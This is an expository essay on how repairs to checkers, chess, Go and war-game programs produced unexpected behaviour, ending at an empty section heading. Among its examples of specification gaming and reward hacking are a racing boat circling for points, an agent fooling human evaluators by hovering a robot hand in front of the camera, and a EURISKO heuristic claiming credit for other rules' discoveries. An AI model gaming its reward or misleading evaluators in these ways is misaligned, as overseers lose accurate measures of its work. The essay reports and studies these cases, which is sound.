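# Engineering fixes in game-playing systems and the behaviour they unexpectedly produced

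## How game-playing programs are built and repaired

A game-playing program chooses moves in a game such as checkers, chess, Go or a video game. Researchers have worked on such programs since about 1950, partly because games are convenient test problems. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, thought chess was the ideal place to start, partly because it has exact rules and an exact goal, checkmate. Games also take little computing power to simulate and often run faster than real time, as Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by learning systems.

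Builders don't get a strong game-playing program right on the first attempt. When the program does something foolish, they change the part that seems responsible. Some of these small repairs led to behaviour that nobody had planned. In other cases, the behaviour had an ordinary explanation, but observers misinterpreted it. Telling these cases apart requires some knowledge of how a program chooses a move. There are two main designs.

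### Programs that search

In the older design, the program looks ahead through possible moves and replies before choosing a move. This is called search, and programmers measure its depth in plies, where a ply is one move by one player.

Searching to the end of the game would give perfect play, but Shannon showed that this is hopeless in chess. A typical position offers about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly 1,000 possibilities, and a 40-move game gives about 10^120. A machine that checked one line of play every microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move. The program therefore has to stop early and estimate how good the resulting positions are. It does this with an evaluation function, a formula that scores a position without looking further ahead. Shannon's illustrative formula compares the two sides count by count. With Δ standing for White's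 number minus Black's, it comes to:

score = 200ΔK + 9ΔQ + 5ΔR + 3(ΔB + ΔN) + ΔP − 0.5ΔW + 0.1ΔM + further terms

Here K, Q, R, B, N and P stand for kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns, W for pawn weaknesses (doubled, backward and isolated pawns) and M for legal moves. If White is a rook ahead but has one extra doubled pawn and four fewer legal moves than Black, the score is 5 − 0.5 − 0.4 = 4.1 in White's favour. Shannon called the weights 0.5 and 0.1 his own rough estimates.

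Search and evaluation come together in minimax, the rule of assuming that the opponent will make the best reply. Suppose White has three possible moves and Black has three replies to each. The program scores all nine resulting positions:

| White's move | Black's reply 1 | Black's reply 2 | Black's reply 3 | Value of the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +4 | +2 | +1 |
| B | +9 | −7 | 0 | −7 |
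| C | +5 | +3 | −6 | −6 |

High scores are good for White, so Black will choose the lowest number in whichever row White picks, and that number is the move's value. White therefore takes the move with the highest value, which is A. Move B contains the best single outcome, the gain of a queen, but White gets it only if Black blunders. The nine scores are illustrative, but the three values in the last column match a tree in Shannon's paper. A deeper search works back from the last ply to the first, taking the maximum at White's turns and the minimum at Black's.

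Most early chess programs were based on Shannon's paper, according to the survey *Computer Chess and Search*. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, still combined search with an evaluation function.

The formula can give a misleading score if the search stops in the middle of an exchange. If White's queen captures Black's queen on the last ply, the formula gives White a nine-point lead, although Black is about to recapture. Shannon proposed applying the formula only in quiet positions. He sketched a test that marks a position as unsettled if, for example, a less valuable piece attacks a more valuable one. The program would follow each line for at least two moves, then continue until the position was quiet or it had reached a limit of about ten moves. A search program therefore contains rules for when to stop as well as for how to score a position,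 and a builder can get either kind wrong.

### Programs that learn from reward

In reinforcement learning, the second design, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as possible, without anyone writing down what a good position looks like. This program, called an agent, observes an environment and chooses actions in it. It learns a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (2025) describes a loop in which the agent observes the state of the environment and acts, the state changes, and the agent receives a reward and the new state.

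In a very small example game, an agent starts on square 1 of a five-square corridor, with a treasure on square 5. The observation is the number of the agent's square, and the actions are "left" and "right". The reward is 1 for reaching the treasure, which ends the game, and 0 for every other step. At first the agent moves at random. Eventually it steps from square 4 onto the treasure, and the learning algorithm raises its estimate of the value of "right" on square 4. In later games, the estimate for "right" on square 3 rises too, because that move leads to square 4, and the same then happens for squares 2 and 1. The finished policy is to move right on every square.

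Most algorithms also give later rewards less weight than earlier ones. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the agent tries to maximise r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on, where r₁ is the reward after the first step. If γ is 0.9, walking straight to the treasure takes four steps and is worth 0.9³, or about 0.73. Taking one step back along the way adds two steps and lowers the total to 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. The agent therefore learns to reach the treasure quickly, even though the game has no rule about speed.

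In *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto advise designers to use the reward to specify what they want to achieve, not how to achieve it. This makes the method attractive but also hazardous, because the designer gives up control over how the program reaches the goal. Learning can also be combined with search. Strong modern Go programs search, but they score positions with a neural network that learned from self-play, or games against copies of the same program.

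### Where intention and behaviour part

Four things can differ in any of these programs: what the designers wanted, what they specified, what the code does, and what observers see.

Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, use the example of a robot that moves a mug to distinguish three levels of specification. The ideal specification is what the designer wants, which is the mug in its new place, reasonably soon, with nothing broken. The design specification is the cruder version that goes into the system, perhaps a formula that rewards distance from other objects and penalises slowness. The revealed specification is how the robot behaves once it is in use. "Specification" on its own normally means the design specification, the goal and rules that the designers wrote down. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, use the term more broadly to include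 the training environment and any auxiliary rewards. This reading is more useful for games, where the problem is often in the simulator.

The design specification usually contains a proxy, a measurable quantity that the program optimises in place of the real goal. Dharna and colleagues describe an example from NetHack, a 1987 dungeon game. The real goal, "Ascension", means fetching an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and getting back out alive. A program can easily detect Ascension, but it happens so rarely that an agent rewarded only for it has nothing to learn from. Researchers therefore commonly train agents on the game score, which also rises when the player kills monsters or collects gold. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and repeatedly killed monsters.

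Krakovna and colleagues define specification gaming as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. When the objective is a reward, this is usually called reward hacking. In one of their examples, the designers wanted a robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one and rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face, but the agent flipped the red block over instead. The best-known case is the boat in a racing game that circled for points instead of finishing the race. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) counts an action as gaming if it scores highly on the evaluation but developers or users did not intend it. Neither definition depends on motive. A program can game a specification without any representation of what its designers intended, which the word "cheating" tends to hide.

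Proxy rewards do not always fail. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) summarises experiments in which Pan and colleagues built proxy rewards by hand for nine settings and found reward hacking in five. The same paper describes runs in which the proxy and the true reward rose together for a while before the true reward collapsed and the proxy kept rising, so a builder who checked early would have seen a success. One safeguard is to measure the real goal separately. In *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), Leike, Martic and colleagues did this in a set of small test games, scoring agents with a performance function that the agents never received as reward.

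A program can still misbehave when its specification is good. In a search program, an ordinary bug can make the code depart from the specification. In a learning program, the agent can learn the wrong goal from a correct reward, which DeepMind (2022) calls goal misgeneralisation. Suppose the reward was correct and the corridor agent could also observe where the treasure lay, but the treasure was at the right-hand end in every training game. The agent might still learn only "step right", and would then keep stepping right after someone moved the treasure to the left.

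Observers add another gap, which Rudner and Toner's third level doesn't cover. Krakovna and colleagues describe an experiment by Christiano and colleagues (2017) in which human evaluators judged whether a simulated robot hand was grasping an object. The agent learned to hover the hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp from that angle. Dharna and colleagues report that the researchers then added visual cues to make depth easier to judge. Because the evaluators supplied the reward, their mistake directly affected training. Spectators' mistakes at a chess match cannot alter the program, though they can affect how people describe it afterwards.

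The safety engineer Rob Alexander (2018) remarked in *AI and safety* that the gap between ideal and revealed specifications is not unique to learning systems, or even to software. In his view, machine learning just provides new ways to create it.

### Why builders prefer small repairs

A fix is a local change to a system that aims to solve one observed problem. It leaves the rest of the design unchanged, including whatever assumptions produced the problem. A fix is also called a patch when the problem is an exploit that opponents or agents already know how to use.

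Shannon's paper already contains changes of this sort, although he had only a design and no running program. His evaluation function did not account for checkmate, so he gave the king a value of 200, more than all the other terms could add up to. He also noticed that a machine which always made the same move in the same position would lose the same game repeatedly to anyone who had beaten it once, so he proposed letting it choose at random among moves of nearly equal value.

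From the start, cost was one reason not to redesign game-playing systems. Shannon would have liked a special computer with circuits for chess in place of its arithmetic unit, but he thought it would be too expensive. Limited computing power was another reason. He calculated that even at one microsecond per position, looking three moves ahead for each side would take more than 16 minutes per move, so programs needed some shortcut. Builders of search programs have to decide which lines to drop and when to stop, and each of these decisions is a natural place for a later repair.

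Builders often have to modify learning programs because rewards are too rare to learn from. Agents frequently need denser rewards to find a rare goal within a practical amount of training, according to *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026). Adding intermediate rewards, which is called reward shaping, may take only a few lines of code, whereas developing a learning method that works without them may be a research project. Small changes are also easier to test, because if a builder changes one thing and the program plays differently, there is only one change to examine.

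### Three questions to put to a fix

That last advantage is lost when people retell the story. "They changed the program and then it did something strange" can describe very different histories, so in every case we need to ask whether the fix caused the behaviour, exposed an existing fault, or merely failed to prevent something that would have happened anyway. The best evidence is a comparison of the old and new versions in the same situation. The following examples are invented.

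In the first case, a fix causes the behaviour. The agent in the corridor learns too slowly, so the builder puts a coin on square 3. The coin gives a reward of 0.2 and reappears whenever the agent steps off the square. From square 3, the treasure is two steps away and worth 0.9. Stepping off and back on collects the coin every second step for as long as the game lasts, which is worth 0.2 × (0.9 + 0.9³ + 0.9⁵ + …), or about 0.95. The agent therefore shuttles back and forth and never fetches the treasure. If the coin were worth 0.1, shuttling would be worth only 0.47 and the agent would walk on to the treasure. The fix caused the shuttling, because nothing in the original game rewarded it.

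When a fix exposes an existing fault, it is easy to blame the fix. A chess program keeps running out of time, so its builder makes the code faster. The program now searches four plies instead of two, and it starts giving away knights to advance its pawns. A typing error in the evaluation function values a pawn on the verge of promotion at 50 points instead of 5. The speed-up didn't cause this fault, and the old, slow version gives away the same knights if it has enough hours to search four plies. Undoing the speed-up would make the sacrifices disappear only because the shallower search seldom reaches positions where the error matters.

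In the last example, a chess program tends to capture a certain corner pawn with its queen, which then gets trapped. The builder adds a rule that forbids the capture in that exact position. A week later, an opponent first moves a pawn on the far side of the board, so the position no longer matches the rule. The queen takes the corner pawn and the program loses, as it would have without the patch.

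## Early checkers, chess and war-game programs, 1959 to the 1990s

### Winning now or winning later

Arthur Samuel's *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) describes a program that could reach a won position and then have nothing directing it to finish the game. Samuel, an IBM engineer who worked on machine learning in his spare time, combined search, minimax and an evaluation function, as Shannon had proposed for chess.

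The main term in the evaluation function compared the two sides' pieces, with two kings worth as much as three ordinary men. Samuel set the sign of this term by hand because the sign helped define the task. With the sign reversed, the program would play "give-away" checkers, and learning would make it better at giving pieces away.

The problem arose in what Samuel called rote learning. The program stored positions it had met in play, along with the scores its search had given them. If a later search reached a stored position on its last ply, the program used the stored score instead of the formula. A score stored from a three-ply search already accounted for three further plies, so a new three-ply search that used it produced a six-ply score with roughly the same amount of computation. The program could then store the new score and use it in the next game.

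In checkers, two kings against one is a win from almost any arrangement of the pieces. If a program has stored all these arrangements with the same winning score, every move it examines leads to a stored win, so all its moves score the same. Only one of them may be on the direct route to victory, but its scores give it no way to pick that move. After a wasted move it faces the same tie again, so it can go on moving indefinitely without finishing the game.

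Samuel fixed this by shrinking the score slightly for each ply the program passed it back up the tree. Suppose, for illustration, that a win scores 100, a loss scores −100, and each ply moves the score one point closer to zero. A win three plies away then scores 97 and a win nine plies away scores 91, so the program takes the quicker one. A loss three plies away scores −97 and a loss nine plies away scores −91, so a losing program delays defeat for as long as it can. Samuel wanted both effects. The discount factor that sent the corridor agent straight to its treasure has the same effects, but it multiplies the score instead of changing it by a fixed amount.

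The stored positions exposed this fault by filling the search with wins of equal value, but rote learning did not create it. Samuel considered a "sense of direction" very important even in a program that didn't learn. He reported that several early attempts at learning failed because he had not handled direction properly.

If the remedy deducts too much per ply, the program will take one piece now when it could have won two a little later. Samuel seems to have allowed for this. He made the deduction small and described it as a way to choose between positions whose scores differed only in their distance from the end. He reported no harm from it in his account of the method. Delayed wins nevertheless became a problem again in chess and Go engines half a century later.

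### Losses beyond the last ply

In the opening, Samuel's checkers program searched at least three plies ahead. It searched further if the next move was a jump (a capture), if the last move had been a jump, or if one side could offer an exchange. From the fifth ply on, it stopped as soon as no jump was available. It always stopped at the twentieth ply, because it had run out of memory for moves, and adjusted the score to allow for a pending jump.

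Chess programs of the early 1970s handled the same problem in two stages. They searched all plausible moves to a fixed depth, typically about five plies, and then followed only certain forcing moves, usually captures, until the position was quiet. Programmers call the second stage quiescence search.

Suppose White's rook takes a pawn on the last ply of the main search. The formula gives a score of +1 because White is a pawn ahead. Quiescence search then tries Black's captures. If a black pawn can take the rook, the score falls to −4, showing that White's capture was a blunder. If Black can't recapture, the score stays at +1. Captures are optional in chess, so at each step the side to move may also decline them all and accept the formula's score. The procedure takes relatively little computation, since a position usually offers far fewer captures than legal moves, and every capture leaves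 fewer pieces to take.

This repair solved its intended problem, but programs still made strange sacrifices. Hans Berliner, a computer scientist and former world correspondence chess champion, named this the horizon effect in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program* (1973). He traced it to an interaction between the evaluation function and the rules for ending a search. Anything the evaluation function cannot detect at the last ply has no effect on the program's choice of move.

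Hans Berliner's doctoral thesis, *Chess as Problem Solving* (1974), works through an example in which Black's pawns are about to trap a white bishop. ChessBase's *Darkness on the Horizon (1)*, which retells the example in modern notation, notes that any human player can see at once that the bishop is lost. But the program searches three plies and then looks only at captures.

If the bishop retreats immediately, Black advances a pawn to trap it, and White makes some other move on the third ply. Quiescence search now finds the capture of the bishop, so the program scores the line as a loss of three points.

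But White can first push a different pawn to attack Black's knight. If Black ignores this and takes the bishop, White takes the knight, so Black's best reply is to take the pawn. White then retreats the bishop on the third ply, and the main search ends. Black still needs one quiet pawn move to win the bishop, but quiescence search doesn't consider quiet moves. The program therefore scores the line as a loss of one pawn and chooses it.

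On the next turn the threat is still there. Berliner expected the program to continue by giving up a rook for a bishop, which would again push the trap past the third ply. With Shannon's values of 1 for a pawn, 3 for a bishop or knight and 5 for a rook, and ignoring anything that White gets back for the trapped bishop, the running totals are:

| Decision | White's plan | Program's score | Total once the bishop falls |
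|---|---|---|---|
| First turn | Retreat at once | −3 | −3 |
| First turn | Lose a pawn, then retreat | −1 | −4 |
| Second turn | Retreat at once | −4 | −4 |
| Second turn | Give rook for bishop, then retreat | −3 | −6 |

White would have lost three points but instead loses six. Berliner had seen programs do this for five or six moves in a row, going from well ahead to hopelessly behind.

Minimax chooses the move with the highest score, so it tends to favour lines that the evaluation overrates. This makes evaluation errors more damaging than they would be if they fell on moves at random. The two-stage search created another opportunity for this, because the main search and the quiescence search allowed different moves. Berliner noted that a program could sometimes shift a problem from one stage into the other, where it would get a better but incorrect score.

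The program lost the rook because its search had a fixed limit, not because it used quiescence search. Any fixed limit creates a horizon, and a program without quiescence search would misjudge ordinary exchanges as well. Quiescence search failed to prevent the sacrifices because it examined captures and the threat was a quiet move.

Quiescence search can also fail to detect that a gain is temporary. In another of Berliner's positions, White would benefit from a knight on a strong central square, but Black can drive it away with a pawn. A five-ply search finds that White can exchange pawns, exchange rooks, and then move the knight to that square. The knight arrives on the last ply, before Black's pawn can move, so the program counts it as permanently well placed. White has made an irreversible pawn exchange for an advantage that disappears on the next move. Berliner called this the positive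 horizon effect.

It has a second form, in which the gain is real but the program takes it too early. In one endgame, White can advance a pawn at once and win a knight for it, a net gain of two points. Making two bishop moves first would have forced the pawn through to become a queen, a gain of about eight points. That line runs past the third ply, where the search stops, so the program takes the knight.

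Two chess programs, Richard Greenblatt's of 1967 and a later one from Northwestern University, already included a further repair. They extended each new best line by two plies to check that the reason for preferring it still held. In the bishop example, the extra plies reveal the pawn move that springs the trap, but they would still miss a threat that needs two preparatory moves. Berliner thought developers rarely noticed this because their programs, and presumably most of the opponents, played too weakly for such threats to matter much. He concluded that extending the search moves the horizon but does not remove it.

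Berliner's own program, CAPS-II, applied the same rules for admitting moves throughout the search and had no separate quiescence stage. It regularly looked ten plies ahead and could solve tactical problems that the leading programs could not, though Berliner admitted that it did not play very good chess by the standards of the day. Most later builders instead used faster machines to search deeper, as IBM did with Deep Blue. The extra depth made the horizon matter less often but did not remove it. The Chessprogramming wiki quotes the 1992 version of Tony Marsland's survey *Computer Chess and Search*, which still listed the horizon effect as an unresolved defect.

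Shannon had anticipated that scores taken in the middle of an exchange would be misleading, but it seems to have surprised people that programs would sacrifice material to reach such scores. Berliner found reports of examples going back to 1952, when Christopher Strachey described his checkers program, but no earlier work that properly explained the causes.

### Letting the opponent move twice

Quiescence search lets a side decline every capture and keep the evaluation formula's score for the position. This assumes that the side has some other move that does no harm. Null-move pruning relies on the same assumption to save a great deal of time.

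The technique builds on an older and entirely safe shortcut, alpha-beta pruning. In the minimax example from the first section, move A was worth +1 to White. When the program turned to move B, it found that Black's second reply led to −7. It did not need to examine the third reply, because A was already better for White than B. Chess programmers call such an early stop a cutoff. The sooner a program reaches its cutoffs, the faster it runs, so a way to predict them that takes little computation is valuable.

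Suppose White already has a line worth +1, and the program is examining another line in which Black is a rook ahead and has the next move. From White's side the score is about −5. An ordinary search would now work through Black's possible moves and White's replies to each. A program with null-move pruning proceeds as follows:

1. It skips Black's turn, so that White in effect moves twice in succession. Passing is illegal in chess, but the program can pretend.
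2. It searches the resulting position to a smaller depth than usual, typically two or three plies less.
3. If White still cannot reach +1, the program drops the line. Black was doing well enough without moving, so Black should do at least as well with a move.
4. If White can reach +1, the test has settled nothing, and the program carries out the full search.

With a free move, White might win a pawn and improve the score to −4, which is still worse than +1, so the program stops there. If White could win Black's queen instead, the score would be +4 and the program would have to do the full search. Without pruning, each extra ply multiplies the work about thirtyfold, so a search two or three plies shallower takes far less work, though pruning makes the real difference smaller.

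The reasoning in step 3 fails in zugzwang, the chess term for a position in which every legal move makes things worse. For example, suppose White has only a king on f6 and a pawn on e7, Black has only a king on e8, and it is Black's move. Black's only legal move is king to d7. White then plays king to f7, promotes the pawn to a queen on the next move, and wins easily.

If Black passes, White has to move, and the pawn cannot advance because Black's king stands in front of it. If White's king goes to e6, Black has no legal move and is not in check, so the game is drawn by stalemate. Any other move leaves the pawn undefended, and Black draws by taking it. The search after the skipped turn correctly returns 0. Because that is less than the +1 White has elsewhere, the program rejects a winning line in favour of one that keeps White a pawn ahead.

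Searching deeper after the pass does not help, because the position is a draw if Black can pass. The error is using that result to judge the actual game, in which Black cannot pass.

Programs guard against this by restricting when they may skip a turn. Many do not skip if the side to move has only its king and pawns, or very few pieces, since zugzwang is most common in such endings. They also do not skip when the side to move is in check, because the opponent could use the free turn to capture the king, or when the previous move was a skipped turn. In 2002 Omid David-Tabibi and Nathan Netanyahu proposed another safeguard, verified null-move pruning. When the test predicts a cutoff, the program searches the real moves at a reduced depth instead of stopping immediately.

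The usual guards detect positions where zugzwang is likely, rather than zugzwang itself. They can therefore miss a rare zugzwang with many pieces on the board, and they disable the shortcut in pawn endings that contain no zugzwang. Most programs still benefit overall, because the time the shortcut saves lets them search everything else more deeply.

This drawback was easy to predict. Chess players knew about zugzwang long before chess programs existed, and the shortcut's stated justification assumes that a free move is an advantage. Gordon Goetsch and Murray Campbell published experiments with the method in 1990. In 1974, Berliner had suggested a more modest use for imaginary passes. A program could move its own king around the board, ignoring the opponent's replies, to find out whether a route to a useful square existed. This would give the program an idea for a plan, which it would still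 have to test with a proper search.

### EURISKO and the fleet tournaments

In EURISKO's case, the repair came from the organisers of a game in which the program competed. Douglas Lenat of Stanford University built EURISKO to discover heuristics, or rules of thumb, and to improve the ones it had. Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) lists naval fleet design among the eight subjects to which he applied the program. The fleets were for Traveller, a science-fiction game. In its Trillion Credit Squadron tournaments, players designed fleets of spaceships, each within a budget of one trillion credits, and then fought each other's fleets under published rules.

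Much of the story comes from Johnson (1984), *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, a journalist's article that draws heavily on Lenat's own words. Lenat gave the program descriptions of 146 concepts from the game, such as "Agility" and "Meson Gun", each with a rating of its worth up to 1,000. EURISKO designed fleets, simulated about 10,000 battles between them and adjusted both the designs and the ratings. The rating for energy guns, for example, fell from 500 to 100 after the battles showed that ships could carry enough armour against them at little cost. Lenat left the program running overnight, read the results in the morning, encouraged the ideas that looked fruitful and removed mistakes.

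The worth numbers were a proxy for usefulness, and on one run a heuristic exploited them in what would now be called reward hacking. Lenat noticed that the heuristic's worth kept rising although it did nothing useful. It was searching for new concepts with high worth and listing itself as their creator, which gave it credit for other heuristics' discoveries.

EURISKO's fleet won the tournament at San Mateo, California, over the July 4 weekend of 1981. According to Johnson, most entrants brought about twenty lightly armoured, agile ships, each with one enormous gun. EURISKO's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. In the first battle it lost 50 ships but destroyed 19 of its opponent's 20, which left it with 46 ships to its opponent's one. The fleet also included a tiny, unarmed craft so agile that no reasonable enemy ship could hit it. The idea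 came from a simulated battle in which a lifeboat survived round after round while everything around it sank.

In another paper from 1983, Lenat traces several of the designs to two general heuristics. One was to look at extreme cases, which produced ships with nearly the least agility or the most armour that the rules allowed. The other was to let one thing play two roles. The rules required each fleet to keep some of its tonnage out of the battle as fuel tenders, so EURISKO's fleet used warships as tenders. When a front-line ship took moderate damage, it swapped places with a fresh one from the rear. The rules explicitly allowed this, but according to Lenat players had done it only in desperation, near the end of almost deadlocked battles.

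The organisers then changed the rules for 1982. Lenat reports that swapping places was no longer instantaneous, and that the new rules banned both the ship nobody could hit and a fighter that could fly into battle without a carrier. In his view, the changes opened more loopholes than they closed. One new loophole involved the fleet's agility, which a damaged ship could lower, so one design had the ship fire on itself and sink.

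EURISKO won again in 1982. Lenat told Johnson that the final rules came out only a week or so before the tournament, which would have been too late to develop a winning fleet in the first year. By then, however, the program had general heuristics it could apply to the new rules. One important ship in the new fleet had massive firepower and no defence, nearly the reverse of the 1981 approach. Lenat did not enter in 1983. He said the organisers had asked him not to return and had threatened to end the tournaments if he entered and won.

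If Lenat's account is right, the rule changes created the opportunity for the ship that sank itself. They failed to prevent the second win, though they didn't cause it, because they removed particular designs but left the method that had found them unchanged.

The 1981 fleet is better documented than the 1982 one. petedavies, a player who tried to collect everything known about the two tournaments, had a listing of the 1981 fleet from issue 10 of the magazine *JTAS*. He could not find the 1982 fleet, and *Note to Self* (2025), by a hobbyist, also reports not finding it. Lenat is the main source for the description of that fleet, the ship that sank itself, the request to stay away, and the claim that his designs prompted the rule changes.

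There is one independent document from the time, Housman's (1982) *Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament Rules Modifications*, which drafted changes for the new season in a file dated 4 February 1982. Housman, who ran tournament play, wrote that armoured "Rocks" with nuclear missiles had won in 1981, against many people's expectations. He proposed that a roll of 12 should always hit a fighter, because some ships had become statistically impossible to hit, and he wanted to drop the repair rules from tournament play. This confirms that the organisers were worried about the sort of design that Lenat describes, but the draft does not mention EURISKO or show which proposals took effect. The surviving file's name includes "DBL", Lenat's initials. If he had the draft in February, the late announcement of the final rules may have been less of a handicap than it sounds.

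Players' recollections are less reliable, but they raise fair doubts. In *Eurisko & Trillion Credit Squadron Tournaments*, a forum thread started by the user doomhunk, one participant recalled that limits such as the permitted technology level changed every year anyway, and he doubted that the changes were a response to EURISKO. Another participant mixed up the order of the two fleets. *Note to Self* counts three national tournaments in 1981, with three different winners and no play-off, and adds that the runner-up at San Mateo also had a large, heavily armoured fleet. It gives no source for either claim. If the runner-up did have such a fleet, a human player had reached much the same design without the program.

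The division of credit between Lenat and EURISKO is also uncertain. Lenat credited himself with about 60 percent of the win and EURISKO with 40 percent, and said that neither could have won alone. By his account, the program produced the innovative designs, while he recognised the value of some of them and removed errors that would have wasted enormous amounts of time. An abstract that a user copied into the forum thread *Rules and Game Conventions* gives the 1981 format as six rounds of single elimination, so the first title rests on only a few matches. The result would be hard to test now. In *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win*, a LessWrong discussion, one commenter asked how anyone would know that a new program had matched EURISKO without an archive of rival fleets to play against.

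The organisers expected that new rules might cause problems. Housman said that players had tried out all his modifications in consolation rounds, and readers commented on the draft. One comment, signed "BE", warned that a proposal for concentrated attacks might let players hide huge warships between two small fighters. None of the comments mentions that sinking one's own ship might be an advantage. The players in the trial rounds wanted a good game, whereas EURISKO searched for extreme designs whether or not they made sense as a navy.

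## Moves that observers misread and stories that changed in the retelling

Most of what we know about EURISKO's designs comes from the man who built the program. IBM's Deep Blue is better documented, because it played Garry Kasparov in public in May 1997 and its designers later published a technical paper and a book. Even so, popular accounts of one of its moves include a detail that the designers' words do not support.

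### Deep Blue's last move in game 1

Kasparov won the first of the six games. The game score in Chessprogramming wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997* shows that he had two pawns side by side, each two squares from promotion, when Deep Blue moved a rook to d1 on its 44th move. This did not stop either pawn. Kasparov pushed one of them and the IBM team resigned.

In his book *Behind Deep Blue* (2002), Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed Deep Blue's chess chips, wrote that the machine would have played the rook to f5, giving check and prolonging the game, but a bug made it play the rook to d1. Forum members copied out the passages in *Did a bug in Deep Blue lead to Kasparov's defeat?*, an argument with the chess programmer Robert Hyatt.

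The team had seen this bug before. Deep Blue Jr., a smaller version with 24 chess chips instead of 480, had played a training match against the grandmaster Larry Christiansen. In the first game it reached a promising position and then gave up a pawn for no apparent reason. Hsu put this down to a bug that made the program play a random move, and linked it to how the program handled time control, the limit on how long a player may think. Joe Hoane, who wrote much of the software, fixed the bug on the night after Kasparov's win. By then it had troubled the team for over a month.

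Murray Campbell, the third of the main designers, gave a similar account to the radio producer Stephanie Foo, who broadcast it in *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue*. He said Deep Blue was calculating a move that would hold out as long as possible, then switched to a completely different one at the last second. He also called the move random.

Hsu and Campbell both say that Deep Blue had chosen a move but failed to play it. In popular versions of the story, the machine could not choose a move, so a fail-safe that its programmers had included for such emergencies picked one at random.

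The technical paper, *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001), doesn't mention a random fail-safe either, though it describes the time rules in some detail. The program set two time targets before each search. The normal target was roughly the time remaining divided by the number of moves still to play, less a reserve for technical trouble. The panic target was about a third of the remaining time. With an hour left for 20 moves, the normal target would be a little under three minutes and the panic target 20 minutes.

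When the program reached its normal time target, it usually played the best move it had found so far. It kept searching if that move's score had just fallen by 15 points or more, or if it was still determining whether a move was much worse or much better than expected. It reached the panic time target only once in the match. Because it always had a best move available, a fallback that picked moves at random would have had little purpose.

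This evidence isn't quite conclusive. The paper describes how time control was supposed to work but does not discuss the bug, so we don't know which line of code failed or how the program produced that particular rook move. "Random" may only mean that the move had nothing to do with the search, since a bug can produce an arbitrary move without anyone having written a routine to select one. One forum member, syzygy, made this distinction when Hyatt asked who would program a chess engine to choose a random move.

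Hoane repaired the bug after the strange move, so the repair cannot have caused the move. We know less about what the team did in the month before. Hsu wrote that Hoane "finally" fixed the bug, which could mean that an earlier attempt had failed or that nobody had found the cause until then.

### Did the bug cost Kasparov the match?

Kasparov lost game 2 the next day, resigning in a position he might have been able to draw, and went on to lose the match 3½ to 2½. Nate Silver's book *The Signal and the Noise* suggested that the bug contributed to the defeat. On this theory, Kasparov's team could not explain the rook move and concluded that Deep Blue had calculated very far ahead. Kasparov then overlooked the draw in game 2 because he assumed the machine would not have allowed one.

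Campbell proposed the last part of this theory, but he told Foo that he didn't know whether it was true and that only Kasparov could say. Kasparov answered through his aide, Mig Greengard, calling the idea ridiculous and saying the move had no effect on his later play. Greengard agreed that Kasparov had been badly shaken, but said this happened in game 2, when the machine avoided a trap that computers normally fell for.

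Hyatt doubted that a strange rook move in a game Kasparov won could have caused him to lose the deciding sixth game eight days later. Kasparov lost that game after what looked to Hyatt like a simple mix-up in the order of his opening moves. Hyatt had at first dismissed the whole story, including the bug. He accepted that the bug was real after another member quoted Hsu's book, which Hyatt had proofread more than ten years earlier and partly forgotten, but he still regarded the link to the match result as idle speculation.

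The other side's best argument came from Hyatt's mistake. Before he saw the quotation, he had considered whether the rook move might have been the best one available, which would have meant that Deep Blue had searched incredibly deep. As syzygy pointed out, if an experienced chess programmer could entertain that idea, Kasparov's team could have too. They could plausibly have had a false impression of the machine's strength on the night of game 1, but this doesn't show that the impression lasted into game 2 or affected any decision there. Kasparov's denial isn't decisive either, since few champions would like to admit that a bug had fooled them.

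### What Kasparov saw in game 2

Kasparov's public complaints were about the second game. A week after the match, he told the New York Times that he had met something he could not explain and had to "imagine human interference" (*What Deep Blue Learned From Grandmasters*, 1997). One of the disputed moves was White's 37th. Deep Blue could have moved its queen to b6, apparently winning a pawn, but it moved a bishop to e4 instead. According to Hyatt, Kasparov believed that any computer would have taken the pawn.

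Deep Blue's log for this move survives. The scores appear to be in hundredths of a pawn and the times in seconds.

| Depth in the log | Queen to b6 | Bishop to e4 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9(6) | 53 | not yet preferred | 9 |
| 10(6) | 55 | not yet preferred | 33 |
| 11(6) | 32 | 37 | 182 |
| 12(6), cut off by the clock | not reached | 37 | 199 |

The machine initially rated the queen move highest. When it searched one ply deeper, that move's score fell by 23 points, enough to qualify for extra thinking time under the rules in the designers' paper. The bishop move then came out slightly ahead, so the switch can be explained without a grandmaster secretly intervening.

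Anyone who suspected IBM of cheating would also doubt a log from IBM, so Hyatt also gave the position to his own program, Crafty, about fifteen years after the match. Crafty too ranked the queen move first, found a problem with it after six seconds, and had switched to the bishop move within half a minute. In a later post, Hyatt agreed with another member that the two moves are close. He had seen programs switch back and forth between them, so the time limit may decide which one a program plays. Deep Blue's choice is therefore weaker evidence about its understanding than either admirers or accusers supposed.

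The depth figures have also caused some confusion. Hyatt read 9(6) as nine plies in software plus six more on the chips, for a total of 15. But the designers reported in their paper that a three-minute search covered all moves to an average depth of 12.2 plies. In this log, the machine had finished 11(6) and started on 12(6) after about three minutes. The two sources fit together better if the first number is the total and the number in brackets is the part the chips handled.

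### A repair behind the mysterious play

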